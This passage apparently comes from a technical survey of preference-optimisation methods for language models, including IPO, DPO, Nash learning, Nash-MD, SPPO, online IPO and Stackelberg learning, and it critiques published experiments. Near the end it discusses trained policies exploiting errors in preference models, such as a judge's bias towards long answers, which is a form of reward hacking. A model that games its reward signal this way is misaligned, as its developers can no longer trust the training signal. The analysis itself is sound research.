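h(y, y') = log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − log(π(y') / π_ref(y'))

which measures how far training has shifted the odds towards y. The normalising constant cancels, and the optimal policy satisfies

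h(y, y') = (p(y) − p(y')) / τ

for every pair. Solving all these equations at once is the same as minimising the average squared difference between the two sides, with y and y' drawn independently from μ.

The right-hand side still contains average win rates, which nobody observes. The next step replaces p(y) − p(y') with I(y, y'), a single vote that equals 1 if the rater prefers y and 0 otherwise. This looks wrong, since the expected value of the vote is P(y ≻ y'), which is generally not equal to p(y) − p(y'). It works because h is a difference between a term for y and the same term for y'. Write that term as s(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). When we expand the two squares, the only parts that depend on π and could differ are the cross-terms. With single votes, the cross-term is

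E[h I] = E[s(y) p(y)] − E[s(y) (1 − p(y))] = E[s(y) (2p(y) − 1)]

and with average win rates it is

E[h (p(y) − p(y'))] = 2E[s(y) p(y)] − 2E[s(y)] E[p(y)]

Two random draws from μ are equally likely to win, so E[p(y)] = 1/2 and the expressions are equal. The two losses differ only by a constant.

Each vote then enters the loss twice, once as a win for y_w, with target 1/τ, and once as a loss for y_l, with target 0. Averaging the two squares gives, up to another constant,

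(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))²

The IPO loss pushes the winning and losing responses to a fixed distance and pulls them back if they overshoot, whereas DPO keeps pushing them apart for as long as training continues. Later methods have built on the IPO loss. Calandriello and colleagues generate the pairs from the policy as it trains, and *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) adds a limit on harm.

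### Two responses

Suppose everyone prefers the first of two responses, and both μ and the reference policy are uniform. If a response compared with itself counts as half a win, the first response has an average win rate of 3/4 and the second 1/4. IPO therefore produces the first with probability σ(0.5/τ), which is 51% at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1. DPO produces it 100% of the time at every τ.

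The same value of τ has different effects in IPO and DPO. Near an even split, log-odds change four times as fast as the win rate, so IPO at τ = 0.25 behaves much like DPO at τ = 1. The table below compares them at those settings, again with two responses and a uniform reference policy.

| Share of people who prefer A | DPO produces A (τ = 1) | IPO produces A (τ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
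| 73% | 73% | 72% |
| 90% | 90% | 83% |
| 99% | 99% | 88% |
| 100% | 100% | 88% |

IPO barely distinguishes a 99% win rate from a 100% win rate, which is useful if the difference comes from a handful of votes. But if Bradley-Terry is correct and there are plenty of votes, IPO discards real information. Under Bradley-Terry, reward gaps of 5 and 8 points correspond to win rates of 99.3% and 99.97%, which IPO treats as practically the same.

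### Experiments with unanimous votes

Azar and colleagues tested both losses on small problems with no prompt, in which the policy is just a list of probabilities. The first problem has three responses and one vote per pair: *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *a* beats *c*. They trained each policy for 18,000 steps and repeated every run ten times. DPO put all its probability on *a* for every value of τ. IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy when τ was larger. By the formula above, IPO should give *a* a probability of 45% at τ = 1 and 96% at τ = 0.1.

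In the second problem, one response, c, never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO drove the probability of c to zero at every τ, while IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on τ. They list the data as one vote for a over b and one for b over a, but then neither loss function would involve c, and its score would never change. The result makes sense if c also lost to b. In that case, a model trained with IPO would produce c 23% of the time at τ = 1 and less than 1% at τ = 0.1, and one trained with DPO would never produce it.

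A larger test had 1,000 responses, raters with no preference between any of them, and only 1,000 votes. By chance, roughly 230 responses will appear only as winners and another 230 only as losers. DPO concentrated probability on a few of the responses that only won and, at low τ, reduced some of those that only lost to a probability of about e⁻⁵⁷. Raising τ helped little. IPO also did poorly at low τ but came close to the correct uniform policy as τ increased. In a version with 100 responses and 100 to 1,000 votes, both methods approached the uniform policy as votes accumulated, but IPO needed only a fraction as many votes as DPO.

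These experiments confirm the analysis, but their design favours IPO. When raters are indifferent, the correct answer is the reference policy, so a method that stays closer to it will always do better. None of the experiments involved a language model.

### The four-response example

Azar and colleagues also report a case in which the two methods disagree about which response is best. The win rates, with each row showing how often that response beats the one in the column, are:

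| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.51 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.75 |

Responses y1, y2 and y3 form a preference cycle, and y4 beats each of them 75% of the time. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, IPO is said to pick y4 and DPO to pick y1, because y1's 99% win rate over y2 skews DPO's result towards y1.

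The IPO half is right, since the formula gives y4 78% and y1 12%. But the DPO half cannot be right if all pairs are equally common in the data. A Bradley-Terry fit then ranks responses by average win rate, as the previous section showed, and y4 has by far the highest. The fitted rewards are about 0 for y4, −0.85 for y1, −1.11 for y3 and −1.37 for y2. As a check, y4's predicted win rates are σ(0.85) = 0.70, σ(1.11) = 0.75 and σ(1.37) = 0.80, which add up to 2.25, the same total as its three actual win rates of 0.75. At τ = 0.1, exact DPO would therefore produce y4 more than 99.9% of the time.

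Holliday and colleagues prove that DPO ranks responses by average win rate if each rater ranks all of them and the reference policy is uniform, and they checked their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. The matrix above cannot come from such raters. If 99% prefer y1 to y2 and 75% prefer y2 to y3, at least 74% must prefer y1 to y3, but in the matrix only 25% do. However, the result also holds without complete rankings if every pair is compared equally often. IPO uses the same average win rates, so under that condition no matrix could make DPO and IPO rank the responses differently.

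Unequal numbers of comparisons per pair could explain the reported result. If only the pair y1 and y2 is over-represented, it has to be about 22 times as common as each of the other pairs before y1 overtakes y4. A very small sample could also explain the result. With one vote per pair, y1 would win all three of its comparisons 6% of the time, and DPO would then produce only y1.

The reported policy may instead have come from averaging log-odds, which is ΨPO rather than DPO when Bradley-Terry fails. The remark about the 99% win rate fits this explanation, but with the printed numbers y4 still comes first, since its log-odds add up to 3.30 and y1's to 2.40. The 99% would have to be at least 99.6% to reverse that order. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which explanation is correct. The example is still good evidence that IPO responds to τ, but it doesn't show that IPO handles cycles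 better than DPO.

### What IPO still assumes

IPO scores each response by its average win rate and does not need a reward that explains the votes. It can therefore be used on cyclic data, but it still produces a ranking. In the cycle of three equal camps, each response wins half the time on average, so IPO stays at the reference policy, as a Bradley-Terry fit does. IPO also pools raters in the same way, so an average can hide disagreement among them.

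The score depends on a fixed set of opponents. In the earlier example, A narrowly beats both B and C, but B beats C 90% of the time. With uniform sampling at τ = 0.1, IPO produces B 67% of the time and A 29%. This is less extreme than the 97% for B under RLHF, but IPO still favours B over A even though the majority prefers A.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any fixed μ, there are preferences for which IPO fails to rank the Condorcet winner first. For any given preferences with a Condorcet winner, some μ ranks it first, but finding such a μ requires already knowing a good deal about the preferences. In some transitive cases, the choice of μ can move the best response to any position except last. If preferences are strongly transitive, IPO ranks the responses correctly under every μ.

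Even then, μ affects how strongly IPO favours the best response. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and both always beat C. With all three equally common and τ = 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds of A over B by 3.8. If C makes up only 10% of the data and the others 45% each, it multiplies them by 6, because fewer comparisons are with C, which both always beat. In exchange for bounded rewards, IPO gives up the stability of DPO, whose solution under Bradley-Terry is the same for any μ that covers all the responses, at least with unlimited data.

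The derivation also requires the two responses in each pair to be independent draws from the same μ. If developers pair every answer from a strong model with one from a weak model, single votes can no longer correctly replace differences in average win rate.

Finally, μ has to cover every response that the reference policy can produce. Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses in which y3 never appears in the data, so the loss fixes only the ratio of y1's probability to y2's. If y1 always beats y2 and τ = 1, that ratio is 1.65, and a policy that produces y3 99% of the time has the same loss as one that never produces it. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) argues that coverage is almost always incomplete for language models, so IPO doesn't properly enforce the KL penalty either. The paper proposes a separate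 term that keeps the policy close to the examples used to train the reference model. Starting from the reference policy also helps, but the IPO loss itself guarantees nothing about responses that nobody compared.

### The constant margin

The IPO loss gives every vote the same target, 1/(2τ), whether the winner was slightly or far better. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that this pushes too hard on close pairs and too weakly on easy ones. *C2-DPO* (2025) rewrites IPO as a classifier that gives the winner of every pair the same label, σ(1/2), or about 62%.

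The objection is weaker when each pair has many votes. If 73 people prefer A and 27 prefer B, the votes for A pull h towards 1/(2τ), the votes for B pull it towards −1/(2τ), and it settles at 0.23/τ. The margin is therefore smaller on pairs where the votes are more evenly split. With one vote per pair, which is the usual situation, only the similarities that the network finds between different pairs can have this effect, so the objection applies to most real training runs.

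A fixed margin can also be too small to correct the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that IPO adds its margin to the reference policy's log-ratio. At τ = 0.1 the margin is 5, which multiplies the winner's odds by 148. If the reference policy makes the loser more than 148 times as likely as the winner, a policy with zero loss still favours the loser. That ratio is easy to reach because a response's probability is a product over its tokens, so a difference of about 5% per token is enough over 100 tokens. The proposed remedies are a larger margin or one that varies with the reference policy's bias on each pair. However, the purpose of the margin is to limit how far one vote can move the policy.

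### A reference policy that is already good

*New Desiderata* raised another objection, which Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) develop in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. Suppose that 73% of people prefer A to B on each of two prompts. The reference policy produces A 73% of the time on the first prompt and 50% of the time on the second. IPO at τ = 0.25 multiplies A's odds by 2.5 on both. This raises A to 72% on the second prompt, close to the share of people who prefer it, but to 87% on the first. DPO at τ = 1 has almost the same effect. Hu and colleagues prove that any loss in a broad family including both methods must make the policy worse on the first prompt if it improves the policy on the second.

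Whether 87% is worse depends on the goal. Hu and colleagues want the policy to produce responses in proportion to people's preferences. IPO is designed to win comparisons, and if 73% of people prefer A, producing A more often wins more comparisons. The theorem therefore shows that IPO is the wrong method for matching the spread of opinion, which is a fair criticism if diversity matters, but it doesn't show that IPO fails at its own objective.

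Their alternative, EXPO, comes in two versions. The simpler one defines p_π as the policy's probability of the winner divided by its total probability of the winner and the loser, and p_ref in the same way for the reference policy. It then minimises

(p_π − [λ p_ref + (1 − λ)])²

with λ between 0 and 1. Averaged over votes, this moves p_π towards a weighted average of p_ref and the true preference probability. On the first prompt both are 73%, so nothing changes. On the second, λ = 0.5 gives 61.5%. As λ approaches zero, the policy approaches the raters' actual proportions, whereas DPO and IPO put everything on one response as their penalties vanish.

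This guarantee relies on preferences following the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that IPO was designed to avoid. Otherwise, such as when preferences form a cycle, no policy can match every pairwise preference in this way.

Hu and colleagues also compared the methods on a language model, Llama-3-Base-8B, using AlpacaEval 2. With win rates corrected for the automatic judge's bias toward longer answers, EXPO scored 20.3%, DPO 16.7% and IPO 13.3%, against 4.0% for the reference model. Without the correction, EXPO and DPO tied at 14.6% and IPO scored 11.2%. DPO and IPO used the best settings from an earlier paper but with a different batch size, so either may not have performed at its best. Still, IPO's resistance to overfitting did not give it an advantage over DPO in this test.

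## Nash learning from human feedback

IPO scores each response against a fixed set of opponents, so changing the set can change which response ranks first. The goal of Nash learning is instead a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every possible opponent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a training method for language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a person would choose the first. They then train the policy against opponents, using the preference model to compare their responses.

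### The preference game

Two players each choose a policy. Both policies answer the same prompt, and the first player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer:

P(π ≻ π') = E[P(y ≻ y')], with y drawn from π and y' from π'

The second player gets the rest, so the payoffs always add up to 1. The aim is to find the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

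If the players could only pick single responses, a preference cycle would leave them with no stable choice, since every response would lose to some other response. But a policy can mix responses, and the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem applies. If v is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee, the theorem implies that the second player can keep the first player's payoff from exceeding v, and so can guarantee 1 − v. The game is symmetric, so both players can guarantee the same amount, and v must be 1/2. Some policy therefore wins at least half the time against every opponent, and two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium.

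This proof requires only that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to 1, not that preferences are transitive. In the cycle of three equal camps, the equilibrium policy produces each answer a third of the time and wins exactly half its comparisons against any policy.

### Three types of rater

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference from reward maximisation with three responses and three types of rater. Each type has one firm opinion and is otherwise indifferent. Type 1 always prefers y2 to y1, type 2 always prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 always prefers y3 to y2. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the other two 1/3 + ε/2 each. At ε = 0.1 the shares are 23.3%, 38.3% and 38.3%, and the win rates of the row against the column are:

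| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.500 | 0.383 | 0.692 |
| y2 | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.308 |
| y3 | 0.308 | 0.692 | 0.500 |

This is a cycle: y2 beats y1, y1 beats y3, and y3 beats y2. In equilibrium, each response must win half the time against the mixture, because otherwise a player could gain by producing the more successful responses more often. The probability that y1 wins is 0.117 below one half against y2 and 0.192 above one half against y3, so its gains and losses balance when 0.117 times the probability of y2 equals 0.192 times that of y3. The same condition for y2 is that 0.117 times the probability of y1 equals 0.192 times that of y3. So y1 and y2 are equally likely, each 1.64 times as likely as y3, and the equilibrium probabilities are 0.383, 0.383 and 0.233.

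The average win rates are 53.8% for y1, 50% for y3 and 46.3% for y2, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks y1 first. Maximising the fitted reward without a KL penalty produces y1 every time, although people prefer y2 to y1 62% of the time. If ε falls just below zero, the reward-maximising policy produces only y2 instead, while the equilibrium barely changes.

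### When the equilibrium is a single response

Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no exact ties, the equilibrium is a single response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other more than half the time. They also prove that this equilibrium is unique. Any policy that sometimes produces another response loses to the Condorcet winner. If a response isn't a Condorcet winner, some other response beats it, so a policy that always produced it would lose to that other response.

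An equilibrium mixture must contain at least three responses. If it contained only A and B, and A beat B, A would win more than half the time against the mixture, so producing A more often would raise the win rate against it.

Cycles among lower-ranked responses therefore don't change the result. In the earlier example, where A narrowly beats both B and C, and B beats C 90% of the time, Bradley-Terry ranked B first. Nash learning produces A, the Condorcet winner, because B's large win over C does not help it against an opponent that never produces C.

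Liu and colleagues also calculate how often a Condorcet winner exists when a panel of fixed size ranks n responses. The probability goes to zero as n grows, falling roughly as 1/√n for three raters and almost as fast as 1/n for a large odd panel. They conclude that Nash learning will usually produce a mixed strategy and so preserve minority preferences. But as with their result on cycles, the probability goes to zero because the panel's size is fixed. In the population they assume, the response with the largest weight is a Condorcet winner. Gharat and colleagues also found a Condorcet winner in every dataset of votes on models they examined.

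### The regularised game

As in RLHF, Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty, which each player pays for moving away from the reference policy:

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

This game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ)

where P(y ≻ π*) is the response's win rate against the equilibrium policy itself. It is the IPO solution with the fixed opponents replaced by π*. Because π* is on both sides, the formula describes the answer without giving a way to compute it.

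The penalty brings the Nash equilibrium and the RLHF policy closer together. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium for the three types of rater is about 40% y1, 31% y2 and 28% y3. The Bradley-Terry rewards are about 0.1, −0.1 and 0, so RLHF with a comparable penalty (τ = 0.4, since log-odds change about four times as fast as win rates) gives 42%, 25% and 33%. RLHF produces y1 alone only as the penalty approaches zero, where the equilibrium is still a mixture. The difference is larger in the example with A, B and C, where the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 produces A 53% of the time and B 41%, whereas IPO produced A 29% of the time and B 67%.

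The two objectives can also lead to different policies when Bradley-Terry is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give responses y1, y2 and y3 rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and allow only policies that produce y1 twice as often as y2. The highest average reward, 0.73, comes from producing y1 two thirds of the time and y2 one third. Always producing y3 has an average reward of 0.69 but wins 50.5% of comparisons with that policy. A KL penalty can act as a soft version of such a constraint, so a developer has to choose between a high average reward and a high win rate even when the rewards are accurate.

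### Nash-MD

Repeatedly training the policy to beat its latest version may never reach the equilibrium when preferences form a cycle. A policy that mostly produces y1 loses to one that mostly produces y2, which loses to one that mostly produces y3, and so on around the cycle. The classic remedy is to train against an average of all past policies, but this requires storing many copies of a large model, and only the average is certain to converge.

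Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, needs only the current policy and the reference. The "MD" stands for mirror descent, a kind of optimisation that here uses KL divergence to limit the size of each step. With a step size of η, each round first forms an opponent by taking a geometric mixture of the two policies:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ)

It then raises the probability of responses that do well against that opponent:

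π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_mix))

In the example with three types of rater, suppose the policy produces y1 80% of the time and y2 and y3 10% each. With a uniform reference policy, τ = 0.1 and η = 1, the mixture is slightly more even, at 76%, 12% and 12%. y1 wins against this mixture 51% of the time, y2 57% and y3 38%. After the update, the policy produces y1 77% of the time, y2 12.6% and y3 10.4%. The pull towards the reference policy outweighs the effect of y3's low win rate, so the probability of y3 rises slightly.

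Munos and colleagues prove that each round satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η²

The first term shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by a fixed fraction, and the second allows for overshooting. The proof relies on the fact that the equilibrium policy scores at least 1/2 against every opponent in the regularised game, including the mixture. Steps that shrink as η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) balance the two terms and give

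KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1))

The distance therefore falls at a rate of 1/T, and the guarantee covers the last policy, so there is no need to store or average earlier ones. But the constant is large. With the values from the experiment below, τ = 0.008 and T = 10,000, the bound is 12.5, which would allow the equilibrium policy to make its typical responses about 270,000 times as likely as the trained policy does. The theorem applies only to a policy stored as a table of probabilities, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

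For language models, Munos and colleagues use a policy-gradient version. The policy generates y, the opponent generates y', and training moves the policy's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y) × [P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

A response becomes more likely if its probability of winning exceeds 1/2 by more than the penalty for its distance from the reference policy. Subtracting 1/2 from that probability reduces noise in the updates without changing their average direction. The opponent is again a geometric mixture, but with a separate weight β on the reference policy. The policy trains against itself at β = 0 and against only the reference policy at β = 1.

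This version departs from the theory in three ways. It takes one gradient step where Nash-MD solves for the whole update. Sampling from the geometric mixture over complete responses is impractical, so this version mixes the two models' next-token scores, which gives a different distribution. With a fixed β, the end point of training also isn't exactly the intended equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues show that the mixture at that end point is the equilibrium of a game with a penalty of τ/(1 − β), which at β = 0.125 is about 14% higher than intended.

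### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model agreed with people on about 78% of the test pairs and the reward model on 76%. They then trained a smaller model for 10,000 steps with each method and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, compare the summaries. Against the RLHF model, the results by β were:

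| β | Preferred to RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (best response to the reference model) | 14.8% |

Each figure comes from 2,000 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 2 points that doesn't account for differences between training runs. The drop from 59.8% to 51.9% and the rise to 56.1% suggest that these differences matter.

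The best-response model's 14.8% is weak evidence that training against a fixed opponent is a bad idea, because the model failed to optimise its own objective. It was trained only to beat the reference model under the regularised preference, yet it scored 93.3% on that measure, while self-play scored 98.1%. Munos and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it exploited errors in the preference model, but their own figures point to this simpler problem.

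The authors say they did not set out to show that any method is better. RLHF and Nash learning used different learned models, and all the Nash variants shared the same settings, which were not carefully tuned. The experiment shows that Nash-MD can train a language model, but not whether the equilibrium is a better target than a reward.

### Self-play with one player

Later methods mostly drop the mixture and let the policy play against itself. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that a single copy of the learning algorithm is enough because two copies that start from the same policy in a symmetric game face the same problem and make the same update in every round. They prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches an equilibrium, at a speed set by the learning algorithm.

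Self-play preference optimisation (SPO) samples several responses from the policy and compares every pair, so five samples need ten comparisons. Each response's reward is the share of the other responses that it beats. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on these rewards.

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks, not on language models. When one true reward generated the preferences, SPO learned from fewer samples than a method that repeatedly refitted a reward model. When preferences were randomly flipped, the two methods performed comparably. When the preferences came from several groups and formed a cycle, SPO consistently found the equilibrium mixture, while the reward-model method always ended up with a deterministic policy.

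That last result is not obvious, because refitting a Bradley-Terry model to fresh samples from the current policy can in principle remain at the same equilibrium. The fitted model ranks responses by their win rate against that policy, which is also SPO's reward. At an equilibrium that uses every response, all these win rates are 1/2, so the fitted rewards are equal and give no reason to change the policy. The experiment suggests that refitting doesn't reliably reach this equilibrium.

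### SPPO

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed a similar method independently, under almost the same name. Theirs, SPPO, replaces reinforcement learning with a squared loss. It starts from a standard update for solving games:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

Taking logarithms shows how far each response's probability should move. The normalising constant is hard to compute, so Wu and colleagues replace its logarithm with η/2 and minimise the average of

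(log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η(P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2))²

where P̂ is the response's estimated win rate against a handful of samples. A response that wins half the time stays where it is, and better ones become more likely. DPO and IPO fix only the difference between the winner and the loser, so both can become less likely as long as the loser falls further. SPPO gives each response its own target.

The theorem that the average policy converges explains little about the experimental results. Its proof requires a small η, of order 1/√T, but the experiments used η = 1,000 and three rounds. At that η, a response with a 70% win rate has a target log-ratio of 200, which training is unlikely to approach. Early in a round, the loss instead behaves like an ordinary policy gradient with the win rate as the reward, a connection that Wu and colleagues also draw.

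They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 60,000 prompts, split over three rounds. For each prompt they generated five responses, scored them with a small preference model called PairRM, and trained on the best and worst. They also ran DPO and IPO in rounds on the same prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, where the original model scored 17.1%.

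| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |

Snorkel's existing model, trained with three rounds of DPO from the same starting point, scored 26.4%, so part of SPPO's lead over DPO may come from how well each team tuned its runs. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO raised the score from 22.9% to 38.8%.

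With PairRM as the judge, the order changed, and IPO beat SPPO in the last round. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's preference for long answers, since IPO's answers had grown by 65% on average and SPPO's by 29%. PairRM defined the game for all three methods, so IPO had the stronger final policy in that game. SPPO's better AlpacaEval score is good evidence that it exploited PairRM less, but it doesn't show that SPPO came closer to the equilibrium.

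### Online IPO

Calandriello and colleagues found that IPO becomes a self-play method if the policy generates both responses during training and a preference model labels them. The policy then replaces the fixed opponents in the IPO solution, which gives the equilibrium condition of the regularised game. They also showed that the expected gradient of this online IPO loss points in the same direction as the self-play gradient. A variant called IPO-MD draws its response pairs from the geometric mixture and has the same end point as the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD.

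In their experiments, also on summarisation, they tuned each method separately and repeated every run with three random seeds. With PaLM 2 as the judge, online IPO beat Nash-MD 62% of the time and online DPO 61% of the time. Online IPO and IPO-MD performed too similarly to rank. All of these methods beat a standard reinforcement learning baseline at least 72% of the time, but the comparison favoured them. The researchers fixed the baseline's checkpoint at 10,000 steps, then chose the other methods' checkpoints, from up to 30,000 steps, by how well they did against it.

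Online IPO and Nash-MD aim at nearly the same policy, so the difference in their results must come mostly from how they optimize it. Nash-MD updates the probability of only one response in each pair, while Online IPO updates both, which can make its gradient less noisy. Online DPO, which keeps the Bradley-Terry formula, did about as well as Nash-MD (52% to 48%). On this task, how the gradient was estimated mattered more than whether the objective assumed a scalar reward.

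### INPO and Magnetic Preference Optimization

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO, 2024) applies the IPO technique to one round of the game at a time. As in Nash-MD, each round penalises distance from a mixture of the current and reference policies, but the opponent is the current policy. The derivation of the IPO loss then carries over, with the mixture as the reference. In the notation used here, INPO minimises

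(log[π(y_w)/π_mix(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_mix(y_l)] − η/2)²

on fresh pairs from the current policy. Single votes are enough, so INPO doesn't need SPPO's estimated win rates or its approximate normalising constant.

Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game, which is a compromise with the reference policy. For the three types of rater at τ = 0.1, that equilibrium was 40%, 31% and 28%, compared with 38%, 38% and 23% in the original game. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) addresses this by periodically replacing the reference policy, the "magnet", with the latest trained policy and solving the game again. If the magnet is already an equilibrium of the original game, the penalty no longer pulls the policy away from it, so the process can settle there.

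The original penalty kept the policy near responses that people had compared. SPPO and Magnetic Preference Optimization use a moving reference, which limits how far the policy moves in each round, but over many rounds the policy can drift to responses on which nobody has checked the preference model.

### Stackelberg learning

In the Nash game both players move at once, whereas in a Stackelberg game a Leader moves first and a Follower sees the move before replying. Stackelberg learning from human feedback trains a Leader to answer the prompt and a Follower to produce an answer that people would prefer to the Leader's. The Follower can then revise first drafts.

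Randomizing does not protect the Leader, because the Follower sees the actual response. Without a KL penalty, the Leader's best choice is the response with the highest win rate against its toughest rival. For the three types of rater, y1 wins 38% of the time against its toughest rival, while y2 and y3 each win 31%. The Leader therefore produces y1, and the Follower replies with y2. When there is a Condorcet winner, the Leader chooses it, as in the Nash game.

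Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) prove in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that a general class of such games has a unique equilibrium when both players' objectives include a KL penalty. They mainly apply this to a game in which the Follower looks for responses that make five preference models disagree and the Leader tries to prevent this. In a small test with a language model as the judge, their Leader won 54.9% of comparisons with a Nash-trained policy and 50.7% with the Leader from Stackelberg learning. Neither result settles which solution concept is better, but the Nash policy was trained for a high win rate and still lost to a Leader that was not, which suggests that errors in the preference model made the Nash policy worse.

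### The Markov-chain approach

Another way to turn pairwise preferences into a policy is to compare responses in an endless series, starting from any response. At each step, a randomly chosen rater compares the current response with a newly drawn one and decides which stays. The policy produces each response in proportion to the time it spends as the current one. *Iterative Ranking from Pair-wise Comparisons* (2012) used this kind of Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the current item, to rank items in general.

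If Bradley-Terry holds and the challengers come from the reference policy, the chain's stationary distribution is exactly the RLHF solution at τ = 1. The flow between any two responses y and y' balances when their probabilities, each divided by its reference probability, have the ratio exp(r(y) − r(y')). The chain also has a stationary distribution when no reward function represents the preferences. The table below compares the solution concepts on the two running examples, with no KL penalty and uniformly drawn challengers.

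| | Three types of rater (y1, y2, y3) | A beats B and C narrowly, B beats C easily |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward maximisation | y1 always | B always |
| Nash equilibrium | 38%, 38%, 23% | A always |
| Stackelberg Leader | y1 always | A always |
| Markov chain | 37%, 31%, 33% | A 38%, B 47%, C 15% |

The Markov chain can rank a Condorcet winner second because it gives another response credit for beating a third. It does reflect how divided people are. If the only two responses are A and B, and 51% of people prefer A, the chain produces A 51% of the time, while the Nash equilibrium always produces A. But the chain is sensitive to duplicates. Adding a reworded copy of A that is as likely as A or B to be the challenger raises the combined share of the two versions to 68%. The Nash equilibrium still produces only these two versions, in any mix.

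### Errors in the preference model

All of these methods find an equilibrium of the learned preferences, which can be inaccurate. To measure this error, Formenti and colleagues trained five pairwise models on 89,625 comparisons labelled by a language model, which stood in for people. On new prompts, the models' average prediction disagreed with the labels 24% of the time. The error rate was 8% on the tenth of pairs where the five models agreed most and 41% on the tenth where they disagreed most.

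They then trained policies to seek out disagreement. In 9.6% of the pairs these policies produced, disagreement crossed a high threshold and the labeller's preference was reversed, up from 4.4% for the untrained policies. Across all pairs, however, reversals fell from 34% to 19%, so training against the models' uncertainty did not make errors more common overall. The test used small models and an artificial labeller, but it shows that a policy can learn to find where a preference model is unreliable.

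Training a Nash policy creates a similar incentive to exploit errors in the preference model. If the model wrongly predicts that raters would prefer one odd response to every other, that response becomes a Condorcet winner in the learned game, and the equilibrium policy produces only that response. A reward model that overrates a response causes the same problem, but a pairwise model has many more opportunities for error. For 100 responses, a reward model assigns 100 scores, while a pairwise model has to predict preferences for 4,950 pairs.

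Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive than reward maximisation to small changes in the population. This is true in their example, where the cycle persists as ε changes, but not near a tie between two responses. If the estimated preference for A over B moves from 51% to 49%, the equilibrium without a KL penalty jumps from always choosing A to always choosing B.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* argues that a preference model should depend less than a reward model on which pairs developers collect. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a preference model learns the true preference probability for every pair in the data, regardless of how the pairs were sampled. This is an advantage over Bradley-Terry. With limited data, a preference model is still most accurate on the kinds of pairs most common in its training data.

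### Order and stability

The existence proof and the argument that one player is enough both require P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1. A network that reads the two responses in order may not satisfy this. A constant bonus for the first position would be harmless in training because it raises every response's score equally, but a bonus that varies between pairs changes which responses score well and can create cycles that no rater's preferences contain.

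The remedy is to run the preference model in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of runs. In Xu and colleagues' work on AI judges, described earlier, cycles between models appeared only when the judge saw each pair once, which suggests that using both orders matters. The same problem can affect evaluation. Munos and colleagues describe the prompt they gave PaLM 2, with one summary labelled 1 and the other 2, but do not mention swapping them. Formenti and colleagues randomised the order each time they queried their labeller about a generated pair.

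The proofs also assume that the preference function stays fixed while the policy changes. Random inconsistency in raters' choices has little effect. If raters flip 10% of their choices at random, every win rate moves a fifth of the way towards 50%. The equilibrium of the unregularised game stays the same, and the equilibrium of the regularised game changes as if τ were 25% higher.

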